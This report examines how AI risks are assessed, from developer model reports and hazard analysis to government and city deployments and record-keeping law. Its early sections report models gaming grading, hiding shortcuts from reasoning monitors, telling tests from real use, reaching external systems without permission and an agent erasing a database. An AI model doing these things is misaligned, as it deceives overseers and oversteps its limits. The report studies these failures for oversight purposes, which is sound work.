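Test results can change a developer's plans well before a release decision. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An assessment that began only when the model was ready for customers would have come too late for the operators of those systems.

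Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, at the end of September (Riley (2026), *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*), and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*). Giving defenders a head start is itself a safeguard, and it probably reflects what Google thought the model could do for attackers. The assessment seems to have affected who got the model first, not whether Google released it.

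Before the general release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the model's abilities against its thresholds, tried to get round the model's safeguards, and looked for cheating and overreach. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading.

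Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The same report says that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Google says it estimated the effect from a small run that was "not part of any production model" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), so the figures do not describe Argon itself.

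Over that run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If there had been 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving.

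Google deserves some credit for publishing this result, which an outsider could hardly have discovered. It used the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result matters to deployers because an AI agent's account of its own work may be least reliable when someone has trained the agent to sound well-behaved.

### What capability tests leave out

A capability test measures something a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats the test score as only one input to an estimate of risk. The estimate also needs a scenario of the steps from hazard to harm, with the likelihood and severity of each.

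Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain cyberattack each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $10 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A new model doubles the success rate to 4%, which a good capability test might reveal, and raises the expected loss to $40 million. But the model also makes the attack easy enough that 300 groups now try it, which raises the expected loss to $120 million. No test of the model alone would have revealed the extra 200 groups.

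A developer may understate the risk of a model by assuming that its safeguards fail independently. If a filter and a separate monitor each miss 10% of dangerous requests, multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% will get past both. If the same technique evades both, up to 10% could get through, ten times the developer's estimate.

Numbers of this kind are much harder to find for loss of control. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that there is no established way to break the risk into measurable steps and no history of catastrophic cases to count. Tests of what a model is inclined to do, rather than what it can do, are also immature. Carlucci and colleagues instead used methods from safety engineering, including STPA.

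Developers do not appear to use a systematic method for finding hazards at the moment. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no such method. The paper also cites a trial in which Google used STPA to study the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The trial did not involve AI models, but it suggests that a company of Google's size could spare the staff to use the method.

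Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic developer that lets an AI agent work on its own code. They assembled its rules from published safety frameworks, other company documents and legislation. Then they checked whether every important instruction had someone to give it and a way for that person to learn what had happened. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

Some of the gaps are basic. The documents did not name anybody responsible for:

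- setting the policy on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent's work;
- reporting incidents.

California's law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might have expected the documents to name someone responsible for at least those. The documents did name someone with authority to widen the agent's use before an audit, but no one with authority to narrow it again.

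The monitoring in the scenario can also take 30 minutes, and the agent may have acted long before then. The agent that erased PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. A test of the model would find nothing wrong, even though the warning would arrive too late.

A company may have someone responsible for each of these jobs without publishing the name, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They add that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They did not test whether closing the gaps prevents incidents. Their work does give auditors a list of questions, starting with who can stop the agent.

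### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that a model's performance before deployment does not reliably predict its real-world risk. They also found that reliable safety testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

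Tests can also miss harmful behaviour simply because it is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, on average, and its developer tests it on 5,000. The chance of seeing no harm is about 61%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the harm will happen about 100 times a day. More testing would help, but much less so with a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, since it could behave well in the extra tests too.

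Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. It also said that long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in a short time, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants developers to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

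Developers have partly accepted the criticism. OpenAI adds safety margins to its judgments and keeps monitoring a model after release. The CBRN assessment in Google's Argon report discusses whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

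These replies are reasonable, but they work better for some problems than for others. A safety margin helps when a test underestimates what a model can do. It helps much less when the model behaves differently outside the test, because nobody knows how large the margin should be. Monitoring can catch that behaviour, but only after somebody, who might be a benefits claimant, has been exposed to it. The developer's monitoring also may not cover what happens inside the benefits agency's own software.

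### What a deployer can take from a model report

Suppose the fictional agency's AI agent reads "close the review" as "close the claim". The developer might well have found in testing that the model sometimes goes beyond its instructions. But the developer could not have known that the agency would use two such similar phrases, give the agent permission to stop payments, or have nobody check its work before rent day. The failure mode depends on all three choices, which the agency made after the model's release.

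A developer can't solve this by trying harder, because the same model might write advertisements for one customer and sort hospital referrals for another. Even a long list of uses would miss most of the arrangements customers invent. Narrower reports have the same limit. Bengio and colleagues deliberately confined their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias and privacy, which their previous edition covered and which a claimant is more likely to care about.

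The agency can still use the developer's measurements. If the report gives a rate of one overstep in 1,000 tasks, and the agent closes 2,780 reviews a year, the agency should expect about three oversteps a year. If the agent can close claims itself, that could leave three households without money. The true number could be higher, because the developer's test instructions were probably clearer than the agency's. A few hundred trial runs on old files would give the agency a better estimate.

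The agency should also find out which safeguards come with the model. A developer may assess a model together with filters and monitoring that run on the developer's own servers. A supplier that runs a downloadable model on its own computers may not have those protections, in which case the developer's conclusion about residual risk would not apply. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, so a supplier in Europe should be able to answer these questions. A public agency that must complete an assessment under Article 27 could attach the answers.

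Finally, the report has to cover the model the agency is using. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied mainly on evidence from Claude Opus 4 and set out the conditions under which it would cover a later model. Anthropic concluded that it covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agency's supplier had switched from Opus to Sonnet 4.5 to save money, the agent might have looked the same to caseworkers, but the report would no longer have applied. The agency can prepare for such a change by recording the model version with each decision, keeping its own copy of the report, and requiring the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

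## Inventories, audits and case reports of systems in use

An agency can have a legal duty to assess a system, a good method and a detailed report from the developer, and still start using the system before anyone has finished assessing it. Inventories, audits and press reports on systems in use can reveal when this has happened. Two useful questions about each system are whether the assessment was finished before the system was used, and whether it identified the failure that later mattered.

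### US federal agencies after the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. After the 3 April 2026 deadline in White House memo M-25-21, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had applied the memo's minimum practices to their high-impact uses. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes 15 of the agencies, which fall into roughly six groups. It gives no overall tally.

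| Position after the deadline | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reported full compliance, with no visible gap | Labor, Veterans Affairs | 2 |
| Published an inventory with some practices unfinished or missing | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency | 3 |
| Reclassified all its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Energy | 1 |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | 3 |
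| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration | 1 |
| Did not reply and had published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | 5 |

The article does not describe the other 13 agencies, so the table can't give a compliance rate for the whole government. The groups also overlap in a way the table doesn't show, since the Environmental Protection Agency both reclassified a records system and left practices unfinished on another tool.

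Veterans Affairs did the most work, filling in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or returned them to pre-deployment, which is what such a deadline should achieve. The Department of Labor had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

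Reclassifying a system can be a way to avoid work, but it can also be correct. The Department of Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot products at a national laboratory. These are general office tools, and plausibly neither was a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

A completed field shows that somebody answered the question, but not how good the tests were or whether the assessor thought of the right failures. Even the basic facts have been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. In a separate review, GAO checked the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory and found that one was not AI.

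Inventories also leave systems out. FedScoop reports that the FBI has 139 approved AI uses, more than double the number in its public inventory. A system missing from an agency's inventory may therefore still be in use there.

### Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which controls the border. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people they meet. An agent photographs a face or captures fingerprints, CBP's systems compare them with existing records, and the app displays possible matches with names and other details. ICE says the app began operating on 20 May 2025.

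Before then, the two agencies had examined the app only in a privacy screening, which determines whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. A November 2025 letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and other civil liberties organisations dates this screening to 12 May, eight days before launch, while Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* dates it to February. Both agencies' privacy officers found that the app required a full assessment, but decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient".

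One of the documents they relied on was a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. EPIC points out that this assessment covers the biometrics of people whom ICE is investigating or may deport, whereas agents can point Mobile Fortify at anybody in the street. ICE therefore had an assessment before launch, but it covered a different activity and a narrower group. The screening recorded that agents would scan US citizens, that nobody could decline, and that CBP would keep the images for 15 years even when it found no match.

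The admissions that the two critics quote from the screening concern the collection and storage of data. For a wrongly identified person, the more urgent problem is that an agent may believe the app. Biometric Update reports that agents have sometimes treated a match as definitive even when the person had documents proving citizenship. DHS had foreseen this danger in a 2023 directive that barred staff from using facial recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. EPIC and the other groups asked whether the directive was still in force.

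Their letter cites the case of a US citizen whom officials had described as deportable on the basis of a biometric match. The news story it cites dates from April 2025, before Mobile Fortify's official start, so the case probably doesn't show an error by this app.

Nine Democratic senators urged ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. MeriTalk reports that lawmakers also asked how ICE had tested it. DHS partly answered in the inventory it published on 28 January 2026, which states that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models.

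A searchable copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* shows how far ICE had got after eight months of use. The entry classes the app as deployed and high-impact, and lists all of these as in progress:

- pre-deployment testing;
- the impact assessment and the independent review;
- monitoring and operator training;
- a fail-safe to limit harm;
- an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback.

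ICE left the potential impacts to be identified in the impact assessment. The copy's answer on operator training repeats the answer on monitoring protocols word for word, which looks like a pasting mistake. If so, nobody seems to have read the entry closely before DHS published it.

CBP published its own entry for the same app. According to Wired magazine, CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring protocols, while ICE was still developing its own. Both could be true, because the agencies can check different things. CBP runs the matching models, which the Japanese company NEC supplies, and can check how often they return a wrong name. Only ICE can check what its agents do with that name. This division of work resembles the one between a provider and a deployer, and it can leave a similar gap in monitoring. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes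 that no single entry covers the whole path from the agent's phone through CBP's databases to the consequences for the person.

The government says that ICE only displays results from models that CBP owns and operates, that the app helps officers identify people faster when they have little information, and that existing privacy documents cover it. The unfinished practices also did not yet breach the memo in January, because its deadline was still two months away. But an impact assessment can't influence the decision to launch if it starts after the launch.

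DHS, which had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, missed the April deadline for publishing an update, although agencies had received a year's notice. The update appeared in July. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) gives its date as 12 June and reports that the updated entry still lists the app as deployed and high-impact. ICE now answers the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gives no results or error rate.

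The change doesn't show when ICE completed the monitoring protocols or whether it stopped using the app in the meantime, as the memo required for any high-impact use that missed the deadline. Anyone ICE scanned in autumn 2025 may want to keep a copy of the January entry. It shows that ICE had no finished assessment or appeal process at the time, while the June answers alone could suggest that it did.

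The app's users may also change. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document with plans to issue the technology to local police. Even with a good assessment of trained immigration agents, DHS would not know how a local officer will treat a match during a traffic stop.

### How uses leave the high-impact list

Law enforcement was DHS's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The January inventory contained 205 active uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. The other 46 were of kinds the memo presumes to be high-impact, but DHS decided they were not. Its decisions removed nearly half of the 97 uses that would otherwise have been classed as high-impact.

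DHS usually justified this by arguing that the AI only supports a human decision. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that ICE officers can find people. Another is a set of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect a person. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. She also argues that people can't judge independently of an AI output once they have seen it.

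Froude's second argument is too broad, because it would make almost any AI output a principal basis for what its reader does next. Her point about the towers is stronger, because an officer can compare an address from ELITE with the warrant it came from, but an agent who receives an alert usually has no other view of that stretch of desert. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* adds that the legal test requires only "a principal basis", which can be an important factor without being the main one. On that reading, DHS has interpreted the test too narrowly.

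The July update reclassified several systems and removed information about some of them. CBP downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices are not compulsory, even though the tool had gone into operation in September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard fields, which had all read "in progress". FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that "the file gets thinner" when DHS lowers a system's risk level.

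Some entries also improved. DHS reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE's entry for a translation tool now lists the supplier, the risks and the safeguards, which Bowman called good disclosure. The same entry shows that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

ICE retired another tool, the Hurricane Score, between the two versions. It rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019. In the inventory published in December 2024, nearly six years later, ICE said the tool could give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond and could perform badly because of unrepresentative training data. According to Just Security, DHS's chief AI officer had found that ICE was not testing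 the tool enough for bias, and further tests found no demographic bias. Nobody outside ICE can tell whether either potential failure led to the tool's retirement.

Critics and auditors disagree about the inventory as a whole. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. GAO was checking whether the information was present, so an entry that reads "in progress" eight times can pass.

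A directive that took effect in September 2026 gives DHS more discretion by letting its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Bowman's complaint that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the memo's limits on waivers should still apply to high-impact uses, but DHS's internal bans have less protection.

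### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. An employer can't start using a tool without a recent audit, so this is partly an assessment before use. The law also names the failure in advance, which is that the tool selects one group less often than another. The auditor measures this with an impact ratio:

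impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below it is not a legal finding.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues that looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 5%, or about 20. Nearly all the published results were above 0.80. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it.

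Not every missing report is a violation, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. American agencies have similar discretion over which systems they label high-impact, but they have to list many of the systems they exempt.

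In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

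The audits that exist cover little. Galdón-Clavell cites Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who examined 116 public audits and judged them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". An employer can meet the law's requirements by testing only the software, even if a recruiter's choice of search terms affects who gets an interview more than the software does.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more before it used Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The city had consulted outside experts, tested for bias and chosen a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. It had excluded nationality, gender and age from the inputs. It had also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates,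 who opposed the project.

In bias tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases in its training data, and the gap shrank in their tests.

In 2023, the city tried the model on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

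The assessors correctly identified the risk of wrongful flags falling unevenly on different groups, but tests on old cases misled them about which groups would be affected. The correction may even have contributed to the new bias, though the pilot was too short to establish that. An honest, thorough report written before the pilot would still have misled a Dutch woman who relied on it to understand her own flag.

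The assessment still worked in an important sense, because the city treated the pilot as a test the model could fail. The city wanted to make investigations fairer and better targeted, found that the model did neither, and stopped. Applicants in the pilot bore some risk because their claims were real. Scoring applications without acting on the scores would have protected them, but the city might then have learned less about whether the model's flags were right.

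Single cases like this can show step by step how an assessment fails or succeeds, but not how often, because journalists mostly hear about systems that go wrong. Suppose 200 agencies each deploy an AI system, and half of them assess the risks first. Ten of the assessed systems and 20 of the others then fail badly, and newspapers report all 30 failures. The assessed systems failed half as often as the others, but readers couldn't work this out without knowing about the 170 systems that nobody wrote about. They would see only that a third of the failures had passed an assessment, and might conclude that assessments are useless.

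### An audit of a public employment agency

In her August 2026 audit, Galdón-Clavell examined five years of ordinary decisions at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. An employer sends a vacancy, and one of the agency's analysts turns it into filters and keywords. TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, returns matching profiles. The analyst reads them and sends a shortlist to the employer, who interviews and hires.

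The data covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force, calculated impact ratios at different stages, and repeated the calculation for separate salary bands, sectors, contract types and age groups. She also tracked the gap between men and women each year.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. These overall figures look fair, but the shortlists for particular kinds of job look different.

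| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. The platform and analysts also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salaries were €1,147 lower on average than those for men, and lower in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit of only the share of women hired would have missed these differences.

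Some of the other findings need more caution. The data contains no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the agency may have excluded these candidates, or that somebody may have removed them from the data. She also reports that the agency forwarded to employers 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU, and gives the size of that group as 242. One person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so the two figures can't describe the same group.

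The gap between men and women also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall chance of making a shortlist fell from about 18% to 9%. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink when all the rates fall, so the impact ratio is a better guide. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the improvement seems real, although the data can't explain it. An assessment from 2017 would have been badly out of date for a woman who applied in 2022, even though the audit found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately trying to narrow the gap.

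The audit covered the process broadly, but its funding restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy, governance or reliability. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and about a quarter of the records did not state the candidate's gender. The audit therefore can't separate discrimination from differences between the candidates, or the platform's influence from the analysts'. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that carries out such audits, and she recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers. Her data supports repeated checks, but Eticas would also benefit from the extra work.

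The audit describes no bias assessment done before the agency began using the platform. TalentClue did not share its matching rules or any fairness tests with the agency or the auditors. The agency could still have found one serious failure mode without them, because TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. A team doing an FMEA could have seen those filters on the search screen and asked what would happen if someone used them unlawfully, and how the agency would know.

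The agency would not have known, because it kept no record of the filters or keywords its analysts chose, or of their reasons for leaving people out. The missing records also limit what the audit can do for any one candidate. Among those aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. At the men's rate, about three more of every 100 women would have been shortlisted, but the audit can't identify which three. A saved search might have shown one of them that an analyst had filtered out women.

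## Legal rules on keeping assessments and using them as evidence

Galdón-Clavell could not tell which women Barcelona's analysts had wrongly left off their shortlists, because the agency had saved none of the searches. Legislators write retention rules to prevent such losses, but the rules in Europe, California and Colorado cover different documents for different periods, and they mostly give access to regulators rather than to the person disputing a decision.

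### Ten years for documents and six months for logs

*Article 18* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires this documentation to describe the provider's risk management, so it should contain the substance of the risk assessment. The provider keeps it for national authorities, and Article 18 gives nobody else a right to see it. If the provider goes bankrupt, national law determines how the documentation stays available.

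Providers and deployers can delete a system's automatically generated logs much sooner. Article 19, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. These duties also start in December 2027 for Annex III systems.

Suppose the software company puts its scoring system on the market in January 2028, and in March the fictional benefits agency cuts a claimant's payment after a false match. In March 2030 the agency reopens the case and demands that she also repay the earlier months. The company must keep its documentation until January 2038, but both the company and the agency could have deleted their logs in September 2028, 18 months before she had any reason to ask for them.

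The surviving documents might show that the system matches records by name and birth date alone, and that this sometimes adds another person's wages to a file. Only the log would show that this happened in her case. Without it, she needs other evidence, such as the wage record in her file and a letter from the employer saying she never worked there.

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. An agency that can demand money back for years should arguably keep its logs for as long, because that period suits the system's purpose. However, data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, although it accepts legal claims as a reason to keep data. The cost of storage is a weak reason for deleting logs early, since at 10 kilobytes a claim, a year's logs for 100,000 claims would take up about one gigabyte.

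The 10-year rule has gaps too. The period starts when the system goes on the market, not when somebody makes a decision with it, so the documentation for a system still in use in 2039 could no longer exist. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date, and Article 18 doesn't mention earlier versions. A careful provider would keep them anyway. If the provider doesn't, a claimant may receive a description of the system written after the fault that affected her was corrected.

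Article 27 sets no retention period for a deployer's assessment of fundamental rights. The regulator that receives the results may keep them, and a public agency's ordinary archive rules may apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public bodies to put a summary of the findings in the EU's database of high-risk systems. Most claimants will probably see only this summary, which may not mention people who share a name and birth date.

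### What an affected person can obtain

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the right that comes closest to helping an individual. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

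Article 86 does not entitle anyone to the assessment, the technical documentation or the logs. For a false match, an explanation may be more useful than these records. If the agency tells a claimant that it cut her payment because of wages from a warehouse where she has never worked, she can see the mistake. The same explanation would be much less useful to someone with several employers, who would need to know the assessment's finding that only 12% of the flags in that group are right.

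The right's start date is not entirely clear. The 2026 amendments delayed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the delayed chapter defines them, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the article before December 2027. Until a court settles this, a claimant would do better to rely on freedom of information law or on data protection law, which already gives a similar right where a decision is fully automated.

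### California's privacy and employment rules

California deals with earlier versions better than Europe does. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), require a business to keep the original of each risk assessment and every later version. It can delete them only once the processing has stopped and at least five years have passed since it completed the assessment. Someone who disputes a lender's decision could therefore, in principle, compare the assessment from before launch with the one the lender wrote after complaints arrived.

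A lender that completed its assessment in January 2027 and stopped using the system in 2029 would have to keep the assessment until January 2032. If it used the system until 2035, it could delete the original assessment on the day it stopped. A customer it refused in the final week of use might then find only later versions, or nothing.

Legal commentators differ on what a business must send to the agency. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2026) write in *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* that companies must describe their processing activities in the submission. FPF (2025), a privacy think tank, distinguishes regular submissions of information about assessments from full reports, which a business hands over on demand.

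The regulation supports FPF's account. By 1 April each year, starting in 2028, a business submits:

- its name, a contact and the period covered;
- how many assessments it conducted or updated, in total and for each type of processing;
- whether they involved each of the law's categories of personal information;
- a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that it did the assessments.

A business must send the full report only if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it, and then has 30 days to do so. The agency will therefore know that a bank did four assessments, but not what they contain unless it asks. An earlier draft required businesses to submit abridged assessments, but the agency removed that requirement, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Advice based on the draft may explain some of the confusion.

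Consumers don't receive the report either. From 1 January 2027 they can ask a business how its automated technology handled their information, what output it produced about them and how the business used that output. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that these rules apply only where no human is properly involved. A reviewer counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision. A bank whose reviewers meet this test therefore owes its customers less information about the software.

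Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, an employer must keep personnel records and data from automated decision systems for four years. If an applicant sues for discrimination, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of such testing, is relevant to both the claim and the employer's defence. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, its results and how the employer responded to them.

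This rule doesn't make testing compulsory, and a missing test doesn't prove discrimination. But an employer that never tested its software can no longer dismiss the lack of testing as irrelevant. An employer that found women passing at 0.7 times the rate of men and did nothing may be in a worse position. The tests can show only that the tool tended to reject women more often than men, but the four years of data may show what score it gave a particular woman.

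### Colorado's exchange

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, but it never took effect. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against discrimination, complete an impact assessment every year, and keep every version of the assessment for at least three years after they last used the system. The attorney general could have demanded copies. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new act omits the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes.

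In their place, people get rights over their own cases. A deployer must notify people before using software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and how the software contributed. The person can then ask for the software's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

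Under the act, a review counts as human review only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, looks at the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. A caseworker who accepts every flag would not meet these requirements.

Deployers must keep records for at least three years after each decision, so the claimant who waited two years would still be in time. But the act only requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and these might show that the agency sent its notice but not include the score. Developers must keep their records for three years after creating them. If a developer writes its documentation in January 2027 and a deployer uses the software to reject someone in December 2029, the developer could delete the documentation a month later.

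| | What must be kept | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs | Provider or deployer, whichever controls them | 6 months | These articles give claimants no access |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights assessment | Deployer | None set | The regulator gets the results; the public may get a summary |
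| California, privacy | Every version of the risk assessment | Business | While processing continues, or 5 years after completion if later | The privacy agency and attorney general, on request |
| California, employment | Personnel records and automated-system data | Employer | 4 years | Parties to a lawsuit, through the court |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Records that show compliance | Developer and deployer | 3 years | The attorney general; the person gets a notice and can ask for details |

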